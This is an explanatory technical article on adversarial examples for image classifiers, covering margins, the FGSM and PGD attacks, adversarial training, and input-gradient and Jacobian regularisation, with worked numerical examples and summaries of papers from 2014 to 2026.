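# Margin-increasing adversarial training and gradient regularisation as defences against adversarial examples

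## What is an adversarial example, and what is a margin?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Two families of defence, developed mainly between 2015 and 2021, try to make neural networks harder to fool. Gradient regularisation adds a penalty to training that discourages the network from reacting sharply to small changes in its input. Margin methods push the border between classes away from the training examples. Researchers usually compare both with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against it.

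### Classifiers, logits and loss

A classifier takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of numbers, and returns one of several labels. A neural network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest logit. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so a CIFAR-10 network has ten logits. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 input values in total. MNIST, an easier collection, contains greyscale images of handwritten digits.

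Training needs a finer measure of error than right or wrong, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. With f_j(x) for the logit of class j and y for the true class, the loss is

L(x, y) = log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) − f_y(x).

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class, after a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It is close to zero when the true class's logit is far above the others. Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The same procedure can compute the derivative with respect to the input, called the input gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the pixel values to raise the loss fastest. Attackers and several defences use the input gradient.

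The decision boundary of a class is the set of inputs at which its logit equals the highest other logit. An attack on a correctly classified image has to move the image across that boundary.

### How small is a small change?

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. They found a visually close adversarial example for every image they tried, on three quite different networks. On MNIST, deliberate changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to a person, but about half were still classified correctly. The effect of a change therefore depends heavily on its direction, and random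 noise rarely points in a harmful direction.

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, as measured by a stated norm. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range. Shifting all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, so a budget means little without its norm. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that neither norm perfectly models what people can see. Both are still useful because they make the attacker's powers explicit.

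### One-step and many-step attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a linear model is vulnerable if its input has enough dimensions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values and the weights have average size m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, can change the score by εmn. This change grows with n, so it can be large even when ε is tiny.

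From this argument came the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the loss as linear around the image and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attack moves every input value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the input gradient. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a one-layer classifier to 99.9%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018), a survey, describes an ℓ2 version that moves the input a distance ε along the gradient itself instead of using only the signs of its entries.

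A single step works badly when the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The attack usually begins from a random point inside the budget.

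### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. With θ for the network's weights and δ for the change to the input, the aim is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that does the most damage, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep even that damage small. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered images. This is standard adversarial training when every example has the same budget, but some margin methods vary the budget between examples.

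Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network. Its robust accuracy, the share it classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Researchers have since improved on these 2017 results, but they show why robust accuracy needs to be reported with both the attack and the budget, since it varied with the attack even at a fixed budget.

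The strength of the attack matters in training too. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD, because they had fitted the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. The evidence for PGD is experimental. It reached similar loss values from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, which suggests that a gradient method could not easily find a much worse point. Such a point could still exist, so later evaluations use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, partly to expose gradient masking, in which misleading gradients hide existing adversarial examples.

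### The margin and the logit margin

A budget limits how far an attacker may go. One can also measure, for each example, how far the attacker would have to go, and that distance is the margin. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define it as

d(x, y) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the classifier gets x + δ wrong.

If the classifier already gets x wrong, the margin is zero. Zhao's closely related "robust radius" is the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes, whether or not the classifier is right about x, so a misclassified image can still have a large radius.

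The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. It is a difference between outputs, whereas the margin is a distance between inputs. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes every logit margin ten times larger, but the decision boundary does not move because the classes still tie at the same inputs, so no image becomes harder to attack.

A classifier is robust on an example at budget ε exactly when the example's margin is larger than ε, because the margin is the length of the shortest change that causes an error. Against a perfect attack, robust accuracy at ε would therefore equal the share of test examples with margins above ε. Real attacks sometimes fail to find a change that would work, so an experiment can overestimate robust accuracy on the images it tests but cannot underestimate it.

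### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the margin has a formula. For example, a classifier with two input values might compute the score f(x) = w·x, with w = (3, 4), and assign positive scores to the first class and negative scores to the second. The point x = (2, 1) belongs to the first class and has the score 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The boundary is the line where the score is zero.

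In the ℓ2 norm, the score falls fastest when the point moves directly against w, at right angles to the boundary. The Euclidean length of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit of distance lowers the score by 5, and the margin is 10/5 = 2. The change (−1.2, −1.6) moves the point this distance to (0.8, −0.6), where the score is zero.

An ℓ∞ attacker can change both values by the full amount at once. Lowering each by t reduces the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the point reaches the boundary at t = 10/7, and the ℓ∞ margin is about 1.43.

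Both calculations divide the score by the most that a change of size 1 can take off it. This divisor is the dual norm of w. When the attacker's limit is in ℓ2, the dual norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the weights, here 5. When the limit is in ℓ∞, the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, known as the ℓ1 norm, here 7. With a constant b added to the score, the general formula is

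margin = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

for any correctly classified point. A budget of 1.5 shows the practical difference. The ℓ2 attacker can bring the score down only to 2.5 and fails, while the ℓ∞ attacker reaches −0.5 and succeeds.

The two divisors, the ℓ1 norm and the Euclidean length of the weights, are close in two dimensions. With 3,072 weights of equal size, the ℓ1 norm is about 55 times the Euclidean length, which is another form of Goodfellow and colleagues' point about dimension. FGSM is also exact for a linear model, because the signs of the gradient do not change as the input moves. A linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99% at ε = 0.25.

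With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the true class. To find the distance to the nearest boundary, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) divides each gap in logits by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights and takes the smallest result. That boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose one rival's logit is 2 below the true class's, with a weight difference of norm 1, and another's is 3 below, with a weight difference of norm 3. The first rival's boundary is at distance 2 and the second's is at distance 1. The logit margin depends only on the first rival, although an attacker can reach the second rival's boundary with a smaller change.

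### Why a deep network has no such formula

The formula works because a linear score has the same slope everywhere, whereas a deep network's slope depends on the input. Many networks are made of a vast number of linear pieces, and the formula gives the right distance only if the piece containing the image extends to the nearest decision boundary. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and that the slope changed more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This counts against the simplest reading of Goodfellow and colleagues' account, in which the network is linear all the way from the image to the adversarial example. FGSM can still succeed when the slope changes along the way, but the formula then gives only an estimate of the distance to the boundary.

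Finding the exact margin would require searching in every direction, over a surface with many dips and ridges. Ding and colleagues call the problem "intractable in general settings", so researchers use approximations. The DeepFool attack applies the linear formula at the image, moves to where the formula places the boundary, recomputes the slopes there and repeats until the label changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, the resulting changes averaged 2.3% of the image's length, compared with 12% for FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced DeepFool, do not guarantee that it finds the shortest change. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) notes that it can overshoot, because it stops at the first misclassified point, which may lie some way past the boundary.

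Any successful attack puts an upper limit on the margin, equal to the size of the change it made to the input. A better attack may lower that limit.

### Measured distances

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured such upper limits on 100 CIFAR-10 test images that two networks of the same design both classified correctly. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that caused an error. Dividing the accuracy they report at each distance by the clean accuracy gives how many of the 100 images had their nearest known boundary point beyond that distance.

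| ℓ2 distance | Images with a boundary farther off: ordinary training | Images with a boundary farther off: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

The ordinary network had a boundary within 0.25 of 98 of the 100 images. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, moves each colour value by little more than one step in 255. Adversarial training increased the typical margin from between 0.1 and 0.25 to between 0.5 and 1. However, 28 images still had margins smaller than 0.5, the largest change allowed in training, and clean accuracy on the full test set was 90.8%, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary network.

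Paiton and colleagues then looked for further routes to the boundary, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the ordinary network, the tenth route was still no longer than 0.25 for 89 of the images, so the boundary was close to these images in many directions. In the adversarially trained network, the tenth route was longer than 1 for 81 of the images. Under ordinary training, a much larger network gave nearly the same distances as the smaller one, and the training method made far more difference than the architecture.

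## Why should a smaller input gradient make a network harder to fool?

An attacker has to raise the loss to cause an error, and if the input gradient is small, a small change to an image should add little to the loss. A short calculation turns this idea into a training penalty. The calculation is accurate for very small changes and less reliable for larger ones. It can also mislead, because the gradient's size depends partly on the scale of the logits.

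### The first-order argument

Close to an image x, a smooth loss looks like a flat slope:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL(x, y) · δ.

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss. The term L(x, y) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the product ∇ₓL · δ as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A linear classifier poses the same problem, with its weights in place of the gradient, and the answer again involves the dual norm:

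max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖*,

where the star marks the dual norm. The best change depends on how the attacker's budget limits it. The last column below gives the predicted rise in loss for a two-value input with gradient (0.3, −0.4) and a budget of 0.1.

| Attacker's limit | Best change | Rise in loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | Move every value by ε, following the signs of the gradient | ε × sum of the absolute gradient entries | 0.07 |
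| ℓ2 (Euclidean length) | Move a distance ε along the gradient | ε × Euclidean length of the gradient | 0.05 |
| ℓ1 (sum of absolute changes) | Spend the whole budget on the value with the largest gradient entry | ε × largest absolute gradient entry | 0.04 |

Training on the right-hand side of the formula lowers both the ordinary loss and the size of the input gradient. The attacker's budget determines the weight and norm of the gradient penalty.

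### The papers of 2015

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) gives this derivation for all ℓp norms, with FGSM as the ℓ∞ case. Lyu and colleagues preferred the ℓ2 version because the ℓ∞ penalty does not treat all directions in input space alike. They moved each training image by the attacker's best change and trained on the loss there, instead of computing the penalty itself. This roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

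In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) started from robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that stay good under the worst data within a stated set. Their algorithm takes one step changing the image to increase the loss, then one step changing the weights to reduce it. They described the algorithm as a gradient penalty only in the special case where the image changes stay along the surface where the data lie.

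Shaham and colleagues tested the method on 1,712 adversarial examples that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network got wrong. Retrained networks classified between 56% and 65% of them correctly, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 90.8% to as much as 91.4%. A fixed collection is a weak test because its images were made to fool the original network. Shaham and colleagues also made new FGSM examples against each retrained network and again found an improvement, but this test is limited too because FGSM takes only one step.

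*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) proved that, under mild conditions, a program can compute the gradient for the min-max problem by finding the worst change to an image, holding it fixed and differentiating the loss as usual. Although the worst change depends on the weights, training does not have to account for how the attacker would respond to each weight update. The proof assumes the exact worst change, while the paper's algorithm, like the other two, finds an approximate one from a linear model of the network.

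Soon afterwards, *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) interpreted the method of Huang and colleagues, among others, as an approximate penalty on the input gradient.

### A penalty and an attack that nearly coincide

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss after FGSM. Putting the first-order formula into that mixture gives

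½L(x, y) + ½L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm. One-step adversarial training and gradient regularisation are therefore the same method to first order. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, stated this result for any norm and then tested it.

One experiment compared CIFAR-10 networks of the same design trained with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial examples or seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, regardless of the training method. All the methods also lost similar amounts of clean accuracy for a given gain in robustness. The test attacks could change each pixel value by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about six times larger, so the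 experiment supports the equivalence of these methods mainly for small perturbations, where the Taylor expansion is most accurate.

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, gave the penalty another interpretation. The gradient norm, averaged over the training images, approximates the total variation of the loss, which measures how much the loss rises and falls across its domain. Image processing has long used penalties on total variation. The average can stay low even when the loss is very steep in a few places, so they also considered penalising the steepest slope, which is related to the Lipschitz constant.

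Some penalties use the squared gradient norm, which comes from a small change to the argument. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, removed the fixed limit on the size of the attacker's change δ and instead subtracted ‖δ‖²/(2c) from the attacker's gain. To first order, the best change then has size c‖∇ₓL‖*, and the net gain is (c/2)‖∇ₓL‖*².

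### How small effects add up

Suppose that each of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image's input gradient is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 8/255 then raises the loss by only about 0.0003. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all of them at once, each in the harmful direction, and the predicted rise is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the network originally gave the true class a probability of 90%, this rise would reduce it to about 34%. If each value changed by the same amount but with a random sign, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the loss would typically move by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

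The sum has one term for each input value, which suggests that larger images are easier to attack. Doubling the height and width gives 12,288 values, and if the gradient entries stayed at 0.01, the predicted rise would be four times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed this kind of growth in their linear argument, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the entries do not stay the same size. Networks usually start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to one over the square root of the number of inputs, which keeps signal strength steady from layer to layer. With d input values, the gradient entries shrink in the same proportion, so the rise is proportional to d × 1/√d = √d. In the example, the entries would shrink to 0.005 and the predicted rise would double to about 1.93.

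Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this √d growth for a broad class of fully connected and convolutional networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes that the networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and that these units switch off half their inputs independently of the weights. It also assumes that the weights are uncorrelated, with an average of zero and the usual starting variance. These conditions describe a network before training, and they exclude residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

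The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks at each size. The gradient norm again grew with √d, while clean accuracy hardly changed with image size. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it. The attacks in this experiment were even smaller, at 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of one step on a 0–255 scale.

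### Is image size really the cause?

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) disputes the claim that architecture hardly matters. It describes networks trained to distinguish two images, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. Fooling a fully connected network took a change of ℓ2 length close to 1, while fooling a convolutional network that ignored the dot's position took only about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For a 32 × 32 image, that is 0.03. A linear classifier that has to ignore position can use only the overall brightness, which a single dot barely affects. On MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, fully connected networks were also more robust than position-independent ones with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

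Singla and colleagues then varied the dimension of artificial data independently of the separation between classes. When they increased the number of independent directions in each class from 50 to 200, the average distance to an adversarial example fell from 0.106 to 0.060. When they also added a component that kept the classes well apart, the same increase lowered the distance only from 0.181 to 0.170. Class separation predicted robustness better than dimension did, at least in this simple setting.

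Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, attributed the problem to unused dimensions. By common estimates, the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image vary locally in only about 9 to 32 independent directions. Training data provide little information about how a network should respond in the remaining directions, and an attacker can exploit its response there. For two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on clustered data, Haldar and colleagues proved that smaller attacks can succeed when the gap between the number of input values and the number of independent directions is larger. This is consistent with the results for the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, since copying pixels adds input values but no information. Image size alone is therefore a poor guide to vulnerability, although each explanation still relies partly on many small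 effects adding up.

### The approximation holds only near the image

The Taylor expansion leaves out the curvature of the loss. For a smooth loss, the main part of the error grows with the square of the budget. Raising the budget from 0.5% of the pixel range to 8/255 multiplies the first-order rise in the loss by about 6 but this error by about 39. An approximation that works well at the smaller budget can therefore fail at the larger one.

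ReLU networks can fail more abruptly, because their slope can jump from one linear piece to the next. Suppose the loss is 0.1 and flat for a distance of 0.01 around an image, then climbs with a slope of 100. The gradient at the image is zero, so the formula gives no rise at any budget, but a change of 0.02 in the right direction raises the loss to 1.1. A gradient attack that starts on the flat part may not find that direction, which is a simple case of gradient masking.

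Finlay and Oberman derived a condition that includes the missing error. They used a different loss, ℓ(x), equal to the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the true class. It is negative when the classifier is right and reaches zero at the decision boundary. No change smaller than ε can cause an error if

(−ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* ≥ ε,

where ω(ε) is the most by which the loss can exceed its first-order approximation within a distance ε. A smaller gradient raises the left-hand side only if the gap −ℓ(x) stays large and the error ω(ε) stays small. For all but the simplest networks ω(ε) has to be estimated, so in practice the condition gives an indication of robustness and no guarantee.

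A gradient penalty also acts only at the training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradient norms fell on training images but rose on test images, and that the gap between the two was larger for larger images. A low average gradient on the training set may therefore be a poor guide to the gradients on the images an attacker will use.

### A small gradient with the same margin

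Even where the logits are exactly linear, a small loss gradient need not mean a large margin. Take a classifier with two classes and one logit z, positive when the answer is right, and the logistic loss

L = log(1 + exp(−z)).

If the logit z has slope s, the loss gradient has size s/(1 + exp(z)). With z = 2 and s = 1, the gradient is 0.119 and the boundary is at distance 2/1 = 2. Multiplying the logit function by 5 gives z = 10 and s = 5. The boundary is still at distance 10/5 = 2, but the gradient is now about 0.0002.

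Finlay and colleagues proposed estimating the distance to an error as the rise in loss needed to reach the boundary, divided by the gradient norm. For this classifier, the loss at the boundary is log 2, or 0.693. The table shows the estimate at three scales.

| Logits multiplied by | Loss | Loss gradient | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.045 | 2.1 | 2 |
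| 1 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 4.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | about 3,050 | 2 |

The estimate is meant for small distances, and it fails badly here because the logistic loss is almost flat when the network is confident. Scaling down the logits also shrinks the gradient, but it brings the loss close to its value at the boundary.

Rescaling also separates the gradient penalty from adversarial training, despite their first-order equivalence. For a linear logit, the worst change within a budget ε lowers z by exactly εs, so the true worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(εs − z)). Both Goodfellow and colleagues and Huang and colleagues derived this kind of formula for logistic regression. At a budget of 3, which is larger than the margin, the two calculations disagree:

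| Logits multiplied by | First-order estimate of worst-case loss | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.485 | 1.313 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 5.007 |

Multiplying the logits by 5 almost removes the penalised loss but nearly quadruples the true worst-case loss. A one-step attack would give the true value, because it evaluates the loss at the changed input instead of extrapolating from the original one. Training on attacked images, as Lyu and colleagues did, can therefore correct a problem that an explicit penalty on the same gradient does not.

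Large logits can also make the attack fail, because computers store numbers with limited precision. When the probability of the true class is close enough to 1, the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 defence where this made almost every gradient entry zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant changed none of the predictions, but PGD then found many more adversarial examples.

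One remedy is to attack a quantity that does not depend on the scale of the logits. One component of AutoAttack divides the logit margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, which cancels any common factor. AutoAttack also includes the attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which uses differences between logits and gives the same result whatever their scale. The problem persists where researchers still rely on plain PGD. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that PGD with the cross-entropy loss frequently overestimates robustness, and describes another correction that rescales the logits before computing the gradient.

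## How are gradient penalties added to training, and what did they achieve?

Gradient penalties are older than the study of adversarial examples. To reduce errors on new characters, Drucker and Le Cun added a term to the training loss that discourages the output from changing when the input changes slightly (*Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, 1991). They called the method double backpropagation and returned to it in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). From 2014, researchers used versions of it against adversarial examples. These versions differ in which derivatives they penalise, how they measure the size of those derivatives and how much computing they need.

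### Double backpropagation, step by step

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute derivatives in a neural network. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers with the chain rule. Drucker and Le Cun used a squared-error loss, while Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the cross-entropy loss. Their training loss is

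L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²,

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much a large input gradient counts against the network. Each training update has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the image, which gives the input gradient.
3. Add up the squares of the gradient's entries, multiply by λ and add the result to the loss.
4. Differentiate this total with respect to the weights, by backpropagating through all the operations in the first three steps.

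The last step needs second derivatives, because it measures how the input gradient changes when a weight changes.

The scaling problem from the previous section can appear in a single training step of a classifier with one weight w and one input value x. The classifier's logit is wx and its loss is log(1 + exp(−wx)). At w = 1 and x = 2, the input gradient is −w/(1 + exp(wx)) = −0.119, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is the square of this, 0.0142. The derivative of the penalty with respect to w is −0.022. Training moves weights against the derivative, so the penalty makes w larger, but the boundary stays at x = 0 and the margin stays at 2. In a deep network, an update can also move the boundary, but the penalty may still act partly by increasing the logits.

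Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with FGSM roughly tripled it. The penalty also requires storing more intermediate calculations, and some software could not compute the second derivatives it requires for every operation.

### Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiment

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared four ways of training a small convolutional network: ordinary training, the gradient penalty, adversarial training with FGSM at ε = 0.3, and defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first network's output probabilities. They used the image datasets MNIST, Street View House Numbers (SVHN) and notMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces.

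They tried a range of penalty weights. Among those that kept at least 97% of ordinary accuracy on validation images, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on FGSM examples made against another network. Such examples test transfer, meaning whether an attack on one network also fools another. A white-box attack instead uses the gradients of the network under attack.

They then tested every network on FGSM examples made against each of the four. The gradient-regularised networks were the most accurate on transferred examples at large budgets. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the value used in its training. The gradient-regularised networks were much less accurate against white-box attacks, and examples made against them fooled all the other networks about equally well. On SVHN, a network trained with both the penalty and adversarial training was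 the most robust to white-box attacks and to most transferred ones, but it too failed on examples made against a gradient-regularised network.

Distillation caused gradient masking on MNIST and notMNIST. The distilled network's gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM left the images unchanged. The network appeared robust until it was tested on adversarial examples made against another network.

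Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty increased robustness at least as much as adversarial training. Their evidence came mostly from transfer attacks, which they also used to choose the penalty weight. They compared the penalty with one-step adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues had found could leave a network with no robustness to PGD.

### Did the penalty make networks easier to interpret?

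Ross and Doshi-Velez also noticed that the changes that fooled a gradient-regularised network often made a digit look like the one the network mistook it for. To test this, they showed 30 altered images to each of 11 people and asked for the two most plausible labels for each one. Each image had fooled an ordinary, a distilled or a gradient-regularised network into choosing a particular wrong digit.

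The MNIST images came from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly changes the one or two pixels that most push the prediction towards the wrong digit. The SVHN images came from a repeated version of FGSM aimed at a chosen digit. In the table, a "reasonable" mistake is one where the person thought the wrong digit plausible or could not recognise the image as any digit.

| Share of images | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Gradient-regularised network |
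|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: person chose the wrong digit | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: reasonable mistake | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: person chose the wrong digit | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: reasonable mistake | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

The gradient-regularised network had the highest figure in every row. However, its difference from the ordinary network in reasonable mistakes was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN). The study, which Ross and Doshi-Velez called a pilot, left out adversarially trained networks, and its gradient-regularised networks had a different penalty and shorter training than those in the accuracy tests. They also judged by eye that the input gradients were smoother and made more sense as explanations of the network's decisions.

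In *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) objected that Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty smooths all gradients alike. They proposed regularising gradients selectively, so that those on the most informative parts of the image stand out. They reported better robustness to transferred attacks and more interpretable predictions.

### From the loss gradient to the Jacobian

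A confident network can have a small loss gradient without a large margin, as the rescaled classifier showed. With p_j for the probability that the network gives class j, the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = Σ_j p_j ∇ₓf_j − ∇ₓf_y.

The formula multiplies each logit's gradient by the error in that class's probability, and a confident correct answer makes all these errors small.

The alternative is to penalise the sensitivity of the logits directly. The Jacobian, J, is a matrix with one row for each logit and one column for each input value, and each entry is the derivative of that logit with respect to that value. For a CIFAR-10 network, J is a 10 × 3,072 matrix. The usual measure of its magnitude is the Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

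In the one-weight example, the Jacobian is w and the penalty is w². Its derivative is 2, so the penalty makes w smaller, which also leaves the margin at 2. Shrinking all the logits lowers a Jacobian penalty without making any image harder to attack, the opposite weakness from that of a loss-gradient penalty. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this shrinking because small logits mean low confidence, which increases the loss.

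### Gu and Rigazio's layerwise penalty

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, proposed penalising the full Jacobian as a defence but judged it too expensive. They penalised each layer separately instead. With h_j for the outputs of layer j and h_0 for the image, their training loss is

L(x, y) + Σ_j λ_j ‖∂h_j/∂h_{j−1}‖_F.

The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so the product is small if every layer's Jacobian is small, but it can also be small when some of them are large. For example, if one layer multiplies a signal by 10 and the next multiplies it by 0.1, the signal's size is unchanged, but the penalty on the first layer is still large. The layerwise version therefore restricts the network more than it needs to, and Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that it limits what the network can learn.

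They tested the penalty on four MNIST networks with a version of Szegedy and colleagues' attack, and measured the average distortion needed to make a network misclassify at least 99% of images. The penalty raised this distortion from 0.084 to 0.107 for the smallest network and from 0.095 to 0.106 for a convolutional one. Errors on unaltered images rose from 1.8% to 2.3% and from 0.9% to 1.2%, respectively. Training with random noise in every layer, a simpler method, achieved much of the gain. For one network, it gave a distortion of 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty, at the same error rate of 2.0%.

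### Penalising the full Jacobian

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, arrived at the Jacobian through generalisation theory, the study of how well a network's accuracy on its training data carries over to new data. Their bound on the margin depends on the Jacobian's spectral norm, which is the most that an input change of length 1 can move the outputs, to first order. Computing the derivative of this norm takes a lot of computation, so they instead penalised the squared Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F², averaged over the training images. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so lowering it limits the spectral norm too.

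The exact penalty needs a separate backward pass for every class. On MNIST, this penalty made each batch take ten times as long. For large networks, Sokolić and colleagues used a faster version that treats the input to each layer as fixed and picks one class at random for each image. This version increased the time per batch by 58% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

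Their experiments measured accuracy on unaltered images and included no attacks. The penalty helped most when training data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 60.9% to 66.2% with 2,500 training images and from 87.4% to 89.0% with all 50,000.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, turned the same penalty into a defence. They linked it to the margin through DeepFool's formula, which divides the gap between two logits by the length of the difference between their gradients. That length is at most √2 times ‖J‖_F, so

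estimated margin ≥ logit margin / (√2 ‖J‖_F).

For example, with a logit margin of 3 and a Jacobian norm of 1, the estimate is at least 2.1. Multiplying all the logits by ten scales the numerator and denominator equally, so it leaves the bound unchanged. During training, the penalty lowers the denominator and the cross-entropy loss raises the numerator. The bound applies only to the linear estimate, and the true margin can be smaller.

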